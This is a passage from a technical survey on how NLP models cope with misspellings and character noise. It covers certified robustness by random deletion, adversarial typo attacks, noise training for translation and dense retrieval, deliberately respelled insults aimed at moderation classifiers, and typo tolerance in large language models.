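Protection still differs between edit types. Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and the winning label has 95% of the votes. The more detailed bound guarantees that the label keeps at least 94.4% of the votes after the input loses one element, 85.5% after an insertion and 85.0% after a substitution. The bound for a swap is also 85.0%, but the overlap argument above raises it to 94%.

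The guarantee requires a very high deletion rate *p*. Even if every copy votes for the same label, the formula covers no edits when *p* is below 50%, one edit at 50%, and six at 90%. Ordinary noise training leaves most letters intact, so its rates are far too low for the guarantee to apply.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the classifier reads a program file as a sequence of bytes. The table gives results for one of their two collections of files. The last column gives the median number of byte edits the guarantee covers.

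| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unedited files | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

These medians are close to the maximum the formula allows, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous for a typical file. Such extreme deletion works because the files are long. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left, whereas a sentence of 100 letters would usually have one letter or none.

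### Deleting words instead of letters

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted the method to text by deleting whole words. A misspelled word then counts as one substitution, however many of its letters are wrong. With 80% to 95% of words deleted, the guarantee covered a median of two words in news items and film reviews, and six to eight words in the other three collections of emails and longer news articles.

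Two words are about 5% of an average news item in that test, but less than 1% of an average film review. The guarantee for reviews is therefore much too small to cover the misspelling rates in the translation experiments. Accuracy on unedited reviews also fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, the largest drop among the five collections.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the deletion rate with text length. This raised the average number of edits the guarantee covers by more than 50%, while accuracy on unedited text fell by at most 2% compared with earlier methods. The guarantee still depends on votes over damaged copies, so it doesn't apply to a noise-trained model that reads a text once.

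Some edits should change the answer. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word but have different meanings. If a sentiment classifier labels the first correctly and is guaranteed to keep that label under any one-word change, it must get the second wrong.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) obtained a guarantee against single-character edits without voting. They trained a convolutional classifier so that inserting, deleting or substituting one character can change one label's lead over another by at most a known amount. If the lead is two and a half times that amount, no two edits can reverse it. When the classifier sorted news by topic, 38.80% of the test items were correctly classified and guaranteed against one edit, and 13.93% against two. The classifier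 may also withstand edits to the other items, but the method can't prove it.

### How easily a model detects the noise

The overlap between two strings is the same for every model, but models can respond differently to the same noise. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured how easily a model learns to detect a given kind of noise, which they call learnability.

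Zhang and colleagues gave each text in a collection a random label, 0 or 1, and added noise, such as keyboard typos, to some of the texts labelled 1. A model trained on this collection can do better than chance on new texts only by detecting the noise. Learnability is the model's accuracy on noisy test texts labelled 1, minus its accuracy on the same texts without noise. They repeated the measurement with the share of noisy texts among those labelled 1 ranging from 0.1% to 100%, and combined the results into one number.

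One study tested four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight kinds of noise. Most changed characters, but one shuffled the words of a sentence and another doubled the punctuation. On film reviews, the easiest noise to detect was "leet", which replaces letters with digits, as in "qui3t". Added and missing spaces were the hardest on average. Keyboard typos were the hardest for RoBERTa but among the easier kinds for BERT.

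Noise that a model could detect more easily, or that had higher "learnability", tended to harm the model more when it had trained on clean text. Across three collections of text, the rank correlation between learnability and robustness was between −0.64 and −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The model also tended to gain more from training on noise with higher learnability, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85.

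The link with training gains is probably partly arithmetic. A model that loses more accuracy to noise has more to regain, and both measures use the clean-trained model's accuracy on noisy text. Zhang and colleagues argue that room for improvement doesn't fully explain the link, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that learnability causes robustness.

Zhang and colleagues tested only matched noise, so their results don't show whether learnability predicts transfer. Learnability might predict transfer if a model detects two kinds of noise by the same sign, such as unusual word fragments. Training on one kind could then teach the model to disregard that sign in the other. Researchers could check this by training a model to detect deletions and testing whether it also detects swaps or human misspellings. If the idea is right, transfer between two edit types should be greater when a model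 trained to detect one also detects the other.

### Random typos and the most damaging typo

Training on random edits of one type teaches a model to handle that type on average. But a spammer can try many misspellings and keep one that gets past the filter, so protection against random deletions may not carry over to a deletion chosen to evade it.

Pruthi and colleagues tested this on BERT's classification of film reviews. Their attack tried every permitted one-letter edit to a sentence until the classifier gave the wrong label. It changed only inner letters and skipped short words and very common ones. They compared ordinary training with training on random typos and training on typos that had fooled the model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

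| Training | No typo | Swap | Deletion | Wrong key | Insertion | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| With random typos | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 43.6 | 41.0 |
| With damaging typos | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 50.0 | 47.0 |

Training with random typos raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on swaps, deletions and wrong keys chosen by an attacker, but lowered it on chosen insertions and when the attacker could use any of the four edits. Training with damaging typos raised accuracy in every test with typos, but by only 1.2 points when the attacker could use any edit. Pruthi and colleagues found that these models learned their training examples well but failed when the attack changed words they had not seen in training. The training noise was also light, with one typo per noisy sentence.

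Insertions are so damaging partly because an attacker has so many to choose from. In "beautiful", an attacker can delete any of seven inner letters or make six inner swaps, but has about 200 possible insertions. Suppose a classifier handles 99% of random insertions correctly and its failures are independent. The chance that it handles all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The real chance is probably higher because failures tend to occur together, but a classifier that handles random insertions well on average can still fail when an attacker picks the worst one.

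Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, let an attacker make one typo in every word. The four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" then has more than 431 million possible versions. They added four randomly misspelled copies of each training example and tested BERT on six language tasks. Average accuracy under attack rose only from 6.6% to 12.2%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 83.1%. On one task, recognising paraphrases, accuracy under attack fell from 10.0% to 1.0%.

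Random typos can still harm a model without noise training. Ebrahimi and colleagues made one edit to every word they could in German sentences, then translated the sentences with a character CNN trained on clean text. BLEU was 5.73 after random deletions and 5.63 after deletions chosen using the model's own weights. Random errors in nearly every word left so little translation quality that choosing the deletions better could hardly reduce it further. Chosen edits had a clearer advantage over random ones when the aim was to remove a particular word from the translation.

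The defences that worked better against typos chosen by an attacker reduced the number of different inputs the attacker could give the model. Pruthi and colleagues trained a word recogniser on random typos in every word. It raised BERT's accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0% when an attacker could make any one-letter edit. The recogniser maps many misspellings to the same word, so most of the attacker's choices make no difference to BERT. Training on random typos can therefore help against chosen ones if the model learns to restore words. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a model learns to handle typos more directly by correcting words than by classifying misspelled reviews.

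Jones and colleagues' method gives words that share possible typos the same code, and the classifier receives only the codes. For example, "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt", so giving both words the same code makes that typo harmless. But the classifier then can't use spelling to distinguish "at" from "aunt". Their best version gives only some of these words a shared code, so that frequent words stay distinct. It guaranteed an average accuracy of 71.3% against every permitted combination of typos, but its accuracy on clean text was 10 points lower than ordinary BERT's.

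Codes work better against inner scrambles, because two words can share a scramble only if they have the same letters, including the same first and last letters. As a result, few words have to share a code, and the guaranteed accuracy was 81.4%. Models that ignore letter order have the same advantage on scrambled text.

For accidental misspellings, average performance matters more than the worst case, because people who make them aren't searching for the most damaging error. But an average over random errors can mislead. A model that handles seven of the eight possible single-letter deletions in "trotzdem" would be right on 87.5% of random deletions, and could still fail whenever a German speaker writes "trozdem".

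## Tests on text as users wrote it

Tests on authentic text come closest to measuring whether noise training helps a system's users. They are rare because someone has to collect the text and correct it by hand. The experiments described here date from 2019 to 2024 and cover translation, web search and the moderation of abusive comments. Most use models about the size of BERT.

### Czech sentences from a translation website

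Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, assembled a test from 2,223 Czech sentences written by users of the translation website reverso.net. Each sentence comes with a manual correction and a manual English translation. The difference between a model's translation scores on the original and corrected sentences measures how much the users' errors affect its translations.

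The training noise came from a program that imitates the errors in corrected texts. Náplava and colleagues counted the errors in four Czech collections: school essays, web discussions, essays by foreign learners, and writing by Romani children and teenagers. The share of words with an error ranged from 5.8% in the school essays to 22.1% in the learners' essays. They trained a large Czech-to-English system on ordinary sentences mixed with sentences containing errors typical of all four groups. None of the training noise came from the website's users.

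| System | BLEU, sentences as typed | BLEU, corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Noise training | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Clean training plus automatic corrector | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The users' errors lowered the clean-trained system's score by 7.6 points. Noise training recovered 3.7 of those points, or 49%, but lowered the score on corrected sentences by 0.4.

This is the best evidence that noise training helps with users' own text, but it doesn't isolate misspellings. The program inserts, removes, replaces and swaps letters, and sometimes turns a word into another real word, as in "break" and "brake". It also strips diacritics, changes capital letters, replaces prefixes and suffixes, alters punctuation and spacing, reorders words and exchanges common phrases. The manual corrections presumably remove errors of all these kinds. Some of the 3.7 points could therefore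 come from training on missing commas or diacritics. In a separate test with artificial errors, removing every diacritic from the Czech text lowered the score of the system trained on clean text by about 10 BLEU points.

The recovery share is more than twice the 19% to 21% that Karpukhin and colleagues got on injected Czech misspellings. Náplava and colleagues modelled their noise on real Czech errors, which may explain much of the difference, since Karpukhin and colleagues suspected that random substitutions imitate Czech ones poorly. But Náplava and colleagues also trained their system on far more data, a corpus of more than two billion words compared with Karpukhin and colleagues' 200,000 or so sentence pairs. The result at least shows that the benefit of noise training isn't confined to small translation systems.

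The automatic corrector, which fixed grammar as well as spelling before translation, regained only 0.8 points, or about 11% of the loss. But on artificial errors, correcting the text first worked better than noise training for grammatical analysis and for finding names, which have much smaller training sets. Náplava and colleagues had expected this, because a model with little data has to learn its task and the errors at the same time.

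### Why the amount of noise can matter more than its type

Náplava and colleagues also conclude that the number of errors in a text matters much more than their type. As they raised the share of altered words to 30%, performance fell roughly in a straight line, with similar slopes for native speakers' and learners' errors. Their conclusion is about how much errors harm models trained on clean text, so it need not contradict the experiments in which training on one edit type gave little protection against another.

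A clean-trained model hasn't been trained on any of these errors, so it isn't surprising that one mixture does about as much damage as another. Noise training exposes a model to some errors and not others, so the type of error can then matter a great deal. The mixtures that Náplava and colleagues compared were also fairly similar, since each combined the same eight categories in different proportions. When they added the categories one at a time, spelling and affix errors caused most of the damage in translation, so type mattered somewhat even for clean-trained models.

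They also varied the rate of the training noise, but only for grammatical analysis and only on artificial errors. For each of the four groups of Czech writers, training worked best when the noise rate was close to the group's own error rate. A developer who knows roughly how often users make mistakes can use this to set the noise rate, even without knowing which mistakes they make.

### Reddit posts

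Karpukhin and colleagues also tested models trained on their mixture of four random edits on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with human translations, without adding errors to the posts. Noise training lowered the BLEU score from 21.1 to 20.6 when translating from English to French and raised it from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English. Training on the same mixture had recovered up to half the translation quality lost to injected misspellings.

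Spelling seems to be a small part of what makes Reddit posts difficult. The MTNT paper reports that a spellchecker found no especially high rate of errors in the posts. The posts also contain new words, borrowings from English and deliberate short forms such as "catho", which random edits don't imitate.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Nobody had corrected the posts, so we can't calculate a recovery share. If only two or three words in a hundred are misspelled, even successful transfer would barely change the score. When 6% of Czech words had injected misspellings, noise training raised Karpukhin and colleagues' score by only 0.6 points. The Reddit result is therefore weak evidence against transfer, but a good reason not to expect noise training to solve the problems of social media text. The researchers call the Reddit result preliminary because they tried few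 kinds of noise.

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) improved scores on MTNT by training with noise designed for it. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, this noise combined character insertions and deletions with randomly inserted emoticons, profanity and very common words such as "the". The experiment didn't measure the effect of the spelling noise separately, so the gain could have come entirely from the emoticons and extra words. It also didn't measure the effect on clean text.

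Training on abbreviations generated by a program can also prepare a model for abbreviations written by people. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, asked annotators to write abbreviations into about 100 flight requests and 100 requests to a voice assistant. They trained a BERT model on abbreviations from a program, which dropped vowels ("ppl" for "people") and used a public list of common short forms. The F1 score for marking details rose from 75.9 to 89.1 on flight requests and from 85.2 to 94.8 on voice-assistant requests. These are recovery shares of 83% and 91%.

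Part of this is memorization, because 40% of the abbreviations in the flight test and 74% in the other had appeared in the training data. The annotators wrote the abbreviations on request, so the results don't show how often users would write them. Despite the paper's title, a program took its misspellings from a public list and inserted them into the requests. Training on artificial misspellings recovered 80% to 85% of the performance lost to these misspellings.

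### Mistyped search queries

A search query is short, so one misspelled word can remove much of its meaning. The experiments here use dense retrievers, which turn the query and every passage in a collection into vectors and return the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) notes that no large collection of mistyped questions existed for testing these retrievers, and uses simulated typos instead.

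In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) built DL-Typo, a test set of 60 real mistyped queries from AOL's search logs, with corrections by human annotators. Zhuang and Zuccon ran both versions of each query through seven search systems on a collection of 8.8 million passages, and judged the relevance of every passage that any system ranked in its top ten.

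One study trained retrievers based on BERT and on CharacterBERT, which reads each word with a character CNN. The training noise was one typo per query, picked at random from insertions, deletions, substitutions, swaps and neighbouring keys. In one method, the retriever trained on a mixture of clean and mistyped queries. In the other, called Self-Teaching, it also learned to give passages the same scores for a mistyped query as for the correct one.

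The table gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. For comparison, the last column gives the recovery share on a different set of 43 queries, to which Zhuang and Zuccon added the same kinds of random typos as in training.

| Retriever and training | Real typos | Corrected queries | Recovery share, real typos | Recovery share, random typos |
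|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean | 0.283 | 0.722 | – | – |
| BERT, mixed queries | 0.408 | 0.737 | 28% | 44% |
| BERT, Self-Teaching | 0.433 | 0.725 | 34% | 47% |
| CharacterBERT, clean | 0.297 | 0.716 | – | – |
| CharacterBERT, mixed queries | 0.443 | 0.713 | 35% | 56% |
| CharacterBERT, Self-Teaching | 0.473 | 0.706 | 42% | 65% |

Noise training helped both retrievers with real typos, and the gains are statistically significant even with only 60 queries. The share of the loss it recovered was about two-thirds as large as on random typos. This suggests that much of the benefit transfers to real errors, but the two sets contain different queries, so the comparison is rough.

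The test is also easier than a random sample of mistyped queries would be. Zhuang and Zuccon selected 15 insertions, 15 deletions, 15 swaps and 15 substitutions from users' real typos, and the training noise contains the same types of edit. DL-Typo therefore shows that training on random typos prepares a retriever for real typos of the same kinds. It provides little evidence about phonetic misspellings with several wrong letters.

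CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching scored slightly lower than ordinary BERT on correct queries, so the training improves overall results only if enough queries contain typos. Zhuang and Zuccon found that the two models scored equally when about 8% of queries had typos, and that CharacterBERT's advantage became statistically significant at about 30%.

### Spellcheckers on the same queries

Correcting the queries with Microsoft's Bing spellchecker before retrieval worked much better than noise training. The clean-trained BERT retriever then scored 0.716 on the mistyped queries, almost the same as its 0.722 on the manually corrected ones. With a free spellchecker based on a dictionary and simple rules, the score was 0.475, about the same as that of the best noise-trained retriever.

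Microsoft's spellchecker recovered 99% of the loss on real typos, but only 88% on a larger set of queries with random typos. The noise-trained retrievers, by contrast, did better on random typos than on real ones. Each seems to work best on the kind of error it learned from, since Microsoft trained its spellchecker on large amounts of data from search users. This also helps explain why a corrector did so well here and so poorly in the Czech translation test. A developer without such data would have to choose between noise training and something like the free spellchecker, and the two do about equally well on DL-Typo.

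### Later retrievers

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, retrained the earlier methods under identical conditions and added their own. Their method generates 40 mistyped versions of each query and trains the retriever to keep the representations of different queries apart, so that a mistyped query is less likely to be confused with another query. On DL-Typo, it raised CharacterBERT's score from 0.268 to 0.529. The clean-trained retriever scored 0.643 on corrected queries, so the method recovered 70% of the loss caused by typos, compared with 39% for mixing mistyped queries into the training data. Part of the method's gain reflects a better retriever in general, because the score on corrected queries also rose by 0.03.

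With BERT, the new method recovered only 38%, and its lead over the older methods on DL-Typo was not statistically significant. As in several earlier experiments, noise training was more effective when the model read letters instead of subword tokens.

Tasawong and colleagues also tested whether training on more misspellings of the same query helps. Using 40 mistyped versions of each query instead of one raised the score on queries with random typos only from 0.251 to 0.260, compared with about 0.335 for correctly spelled queries. Using more than 40 brought no further gain. Variety within a query may matter little when the training set has hundreds of thousands of queries, because the same word gets different typos in different queries.

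*Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) still tested retrievers on DL-Typo. Its 60 queries are enough to detect a large gain but not to rank methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths. Later retrievers are also at a disadvantage because they may return relevant passages that nobody judged, which the scoring counts as irrelevant.

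### Millions of typos from a commercial search engine

Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, had a much larger collection of real typos from a commercial search engine. It has 600,000 training queries and about 32,000 test queries, each with an average of six misspelled versions that users had typed. This let them train the same retriever on either random typos or users' typos and test both versions on users' typos.

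The scores are MRR@10, which depends on how high the first relevant passage appears in the top ten and has a maximum of 100 here. CoCondenser is an existing retriever, and ToRoDer is one that Zhuang and colleagues designed to handle typos.

| Typos in fine-tuning | CoCondenser, misspelled queries | ToRoDer, misspelled queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.9 | 74.4 |
| From users | 65.6 | 77.5 |

Both retrievers scored between 83.5 and 83.8 on corrected queries, whichever typos they trained on. On misspelled queries, training on users' typos instead of random ones raised scores by only 3 to 4 points. Compared with the gap between misspelled and corrected queries left by training on random typos, that gain was about a sixth for CoCondenser and about a third for ToRoDer.

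This is the most direct measurement of how much less protection training on random noise gives than training on users' typos, and the difference is modest. The result also differs from that of Karpukhin and colleagues' split-list test, where training on some human misspellings gave almost no protection against others. The likely reason is that millions of misspelled training queries contain far more variety than half a list. Common misspellings probably also appear in both the training and test queries here, which would exaggerate the advantage of training on users' typos.

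The table lacks the scores needed to calculate a recovery share, because Zhuang and colleagues did not fine-tune either retriever on this collection without typos. The closest substitute is a test of retrievers trained only on another collection. CoCondenser, which had no training on typos, scored 24.0 on misspelled queries and 54.2 on corrected ones, so it kept 44% of its score. ToRoDer, which had trained on random typos, scored 44.5 and 58.5, so it kept 76%. The two retrievers also differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without some transfer from random typos to real ones.

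The collection may be easier than ordinary search traffic because of how Zhuang and colleagues built it. They treated queries as misspellings of one another if an automatic spellchecker corrected them to the same query and the users had clicked on the same passage. The test would therefore leave out misspellings so severe that the spellchecker couldn't fix them or the search engine returned nothing useful. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and found no wrong corrections.

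ToRoDer's advantage comes largely from training on typos before fine-tuning. During an extra round of pretraining, a program misspells 30% of the words in each passage and hides another 30%, and the model learns to restore them. In a test with random typos, the score was 19.8 without any typo training, 27.4 with typos only in fine-tuning, 33.0 with typos only in pretraining and 35.1 with both.

Krone and colleagues found the reverse in their chatbot experiment. Extra pretraining on misspelled text left the F1 score on listed misspellings almost unchanged, at 86.8 compared with 87.0 without it, while adding noise in fine-tuning raised it to 94.3. Their noisy pretraining may have been too light to help. It misspelled 5% of words and ran for 9,500 steps, compared with 80,000 steps for ToRoDer.

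### Deliberate respellings in abusive comments

People who want to get an insult past a moderation system misspell it on purpose, in a way that readers will still understand. These respellings are therefore character noise, but they don't come from typing slips or from not knowing the correct spelling.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 such forms from 18 million sentences, mostly from social media and news comments. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code based on how it sounds. It treats one word as a respelling of another if the two share a code and are only a few edits apart, as "republikan" and "republican" are.

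Le and colleagues found that people repeat letters ("diiirty"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and use capitals to add a second meaning ("democRATs"). They compared these forms with the output of three programs designed to fool text classifiers. TextBugger makes edits that resemble typos, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug uses look-alike characters. The table shows, for each program, the share of its altered spellings of offensive words that also occurred in real comments.

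| Program | Used by at least 50 people on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The two columns differ so much partly because the Reddit test covered only five very common insults, while the other covered more than 3,000 offensive words. People evidently don't write most of the machine-made forms. For transfer, the share of people's respellings that a program can produce would be more useful, but the table doesn't give it. A program could generate every human form and still score low because it also generated thousands that nobody writes. A model can also learn from forms that nobody uses, as the translation and search experiments show.

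Better evidence comes from a test of NeuSpell, a spelling corrector trained on known and artificial misspellings. Le and colleagues used it to correct text before passing it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which they attacked by replacing words in abusive comments until the comments were no longer flagged. Without NeuSpell, attacks using TextBugger's edits and attacks using people's deliberate respellings both succeeded about 81% of the time. With NeuSpell, the success rate fell to 66% for TextBugger but only to 74% for the human respellings, so the corrector helped about half as much against the respellings.

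Training a BERT classifier on human respellings from a separate set of news comments worked much better. It lowered the success rate of attacks using human respellings from 72% to 41% on toxic comments and from 82% to 30% on hate speech. But when the attacker could also use TextBugger's machine-made typos, the success rate on toxic comments fell only from 82% to 72%. Training on human respellings didn't protect well against machine-made typos, although an attacker with more edits to choose from would succeed more often in any case.

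Training a classifier on machine-made typos and testing it on human respellings would answer the question directly, but Le and colleagues did not do this. Their attacks also search for the most damaging spelling, so they don't measure how well a classifier does on the average abusive comment.

Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, built a test set for moderation systems. They took comments from a public news forum, discarded those with non-standard words, and replaced one important word in each with a human respelling from ANTHRO's collection. Crowdworkers then judged whether the results were plausible, which left 1,339 comments. Although people wrote the respellings, a program chose which words to replace and the rest of each comment is clean, so the comments are not authentic text.

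Their results for spelling correctors show how far deliberate respellings are from ordinary typos. The table gives the share that each corrector restored.

| Corrector | Repeated letters ("stuppppid") | Missing letters ("stupd") | Special characters ("5tupid") | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70% | 75% | 32% | 76% |
| Bing | 41% | 53% | 43% | 63% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 73% |
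| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 58% |

The overall figures include words with changed capitals, which every corrector restored at least 87% of the time. Bing's spellchecker, which had repaired nearly all the damage in DL-Typo, restored only about half of the words with missing letters and fewer of those with repeated letters. Correcting accidental errors well therefore doesn't reliably predict correcting deliberate ones well, even for a system that learned from real users.

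Respellings also change as moderation improves. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four machine-made alterations that earlier researchers had used to fool Perspective, Google's service for scoring the toxicity of comments. A comment containing "mo.ron" now scored 0.86, although the alteration had originally lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.13. The other three altered comments also scored well above their earlier lows. However, they report that human respellings could still mislead the service. A fixed mixture of training noise will probably become less effective against people who adapt to it, which isn't a concern with accidental misspellings.

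### What users' text reveals about injected errors

Tests on authentic text measure how much harm misspellings do at the rate people make them. In the Czech test, users' errors lowered the score of the system trained on clean text by 15%. Karpukhin and colleagues' injected Czech misspellings lowered it by 12% when they affected 6% of words and by 39% when they affected 25%. The milder setting was therefore closer to what these users wrote, even though their text also contained errors of grammar and punctuation. On Reddit, there may be too few misspellings for any remedy to make much difference. Tests with injected misspellings can't show this, because the experimenter sets the rate.

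Real errors also fall on particular words. The clean-trained BERT retriever lost 61% of its score on the real typos in DL-Typo, compared with 51% on the 43 queries with random typos. The two sets contain different queries, but the larger loss may be because people misspell rare words and names more often, and these matter most in a search. Tasawong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that typos do the most damage in informative words such as names. A list of misspellings drawn from essays or encyclopedia edits omits most of the names people search for.

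Finally, users make different kinds of error together. Someone who drops Czech diacritics may also skip capitals and commas, and a test that only injects misspellings into otherwise correct sentences doesn't measure whether a model can handle all of these errors at once.

Authentic text mixes misspellings with other errors, which makes the effect of misspellings hard to isolate. A third version of the Czech sentences, with only the spelling corrected, would make this possible. Comparing a system's results on that version and the original would show how much the misspellings alone hurt performance. Running the clean-trained and noise-trained systems on all three versions would show how much of the 3.7-point gain came from spelling and how much from diacritics, punctuation and grammar, provided that the corrector treated missing diacritics as a separate step.

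## Large pretrained models and unseen misspellings

A test of transfer needs an error type that was absent from training. Belinkov and Bisk, and Karpukhin and colleagues, could ensure this because they trained their translation models from scratch on TED talk transcripts. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Many web pages contain "teh" and "recieve", so no common type of misspelling is strictly new to such a model.

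Pretraining on text that contains misspellings resembles noise training because the input contains errors while the targets are mostly spelled correctly. After "Did you recieve the", for example, a model has to predict the same words that would follow the correct spelling, such as "parcel" or "email". But nobody controls the edit types or the noise rate, and the model also learns to produce misspellings because they are among the tokens it has to predict.

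The usual baseline for the recovery share, a model trained on clean text, is therefore unavailable. Experimenters can still compare a model before and after extra noise training to measure how much the training adds to its existing tolerance. They can also treat familiarity as a matter of degree by counting how often each misspelling occurs in the training text and checking whether rarer ones do more harm. This is possible with OLMo, a family of open models, because its developers publish their training text.

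### Robustness without noise training

In controlled experiments, Peters and Martins found that recent translation models and large language models are far more robust to many kinds of noise than earlier translation systems. The difference remains even when the old and new models translate clean text about equally well, so better translation doesn't fully explain it. None of the open language models in the experiments used a technique designed for robustness. The language models were also more robust on social media text, where Karpukhin and colleagues' noise training had made little difference.

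The likely causes are scale and training data, but the comparison can't separate their effects because the language models have both more parameters and more complex training than the older systems. Given this comparison, the losses in the TED experiments, where injected misspellings lowered a German model's score by more than 20 BLEU points, are a poor guide to current systems.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave programming tasks with and without typos to versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of pretraining. At each layer, they measured how far the typos moved the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text. The average shift converged during pretraining in every layer except the last, where it grew. The experiment doesn't show whether misspellings in the training text caused these changes, and the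 hidden states alone can't show whether the model's answers improved.

### How much typos still hurt

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with MulTypo, their program for imitating typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. MulTypo follows rules about neighbouring keys and alternating hands. It also makes fewer insertions than other edits and never changes the first letter of a word, because typing studies found that insertions and first-letter errors are less common.

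As a check, at least 15 people per language judged whether each of 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences had typos from MulTypo and half had random edits of the same four types. In English, people accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 with random edits. MulTypo's advantage was statistically significant in every language except Arabic. People still rejected a third of its English sentences, partly because some had typos in 40% or 70% of their words.

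The models came from the Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their tasks were inference, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation. The table shows how much of its average score each instruction-tuned model lost when 10% of words had a typo.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
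| OLMo 2 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in the Gemma and OLMo families, but the largest Qwen model lost as much as the smallest. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust.

The task mattered at least as much as the model's size. Typos in 10% of words hardly changed the Qwen models' performance on inference, but their accuracy on mathematics fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest noise rate. A wrong word early in a calculation can make every later step wrong, while a model doing inference can often rely on other words.

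The effect of typos also differed between languages. With typos in 10% of words, the Gemma models' average score rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell in Bengali, from 47.3 to 42.3. If models learn to tolerate typos during pretraining, they should do so best in languages with the most web text. The English and Bengali results fit this explanation, but Russian fits less well, because it is also common on the web and its score fell from 57.3 to 50.5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that both the amount of data and familiarity with the Latin script matter.

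### Human misspellings against random edits

Human misspellings should also do less harm than random edits, because the model has seen more of them during pretraining. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in English, German, French and Hindi. They compared random edits, MulTypo's typos and human errors from Wikipedia's edit history, which a program injected into the same test sets. Higher scores are better.

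| Task | Random edits, 10% | Human errors, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Random edits, 40% | Human errors, 40% | MulTypo, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 56.25 | 57.65 | 55.83 | 48.83 | 50.20 | 49.30 |
| Reading | 74.83 | 73.07 | 76.58 | 63.20 | 63.62 | 64.90 |
| Knowledge | 35.73 | 37.80 | 43.43 | 33.20 | 33.90 | 37.52 |
| Mathematics | 46.90 | 53.30 | 53.80 | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |
| Translation | 35.47 | 35.20 | 35.35 | 30.16 | 28.12 | 31.39 |

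Human errors did less harm than random edits in seven of these ten comparisons, but most of the differences were small. At a rate of 70%, human errors did more harm in four of the five tasks. The Wikipedia collection also includes words replaced by others with different meanings, and training on misspellings would not help a model undo those replacements.

MulTypo's typos were usually the mildest of the three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle them well because similar typos occur in pretraining text, but if that were the main reason, the human errors should have been at least as easy. MulTypo may simply damage the text less, since it preserves the start of each word and doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether their random program also spares numbers. If it doesn't, it makes some problems impossible to solve, which would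 help explain why the gaps are largest in mathematics.

In a separate comparison using a Qwen model, MulTypo's typos also harmed reading comprehension significantly less than random edits did, at all three noise rates. The difference was not significant on inference or on knowledge questions.

A second comparison of human and synthetic errors measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than how often it is right. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in the words of an answer in order of confidence instead of from left to right. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

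The main model, LLaDA 8B, solved 400 school mathematics problems. For the human errors, a program replaced 15.9% of the words with entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings.

| Text of the problem | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.666 |
| Human misspellings | 0.633 |
| Swapped letters | 0.575 |
| Swapped letters, only problems whose numbers survived | 0.550 |

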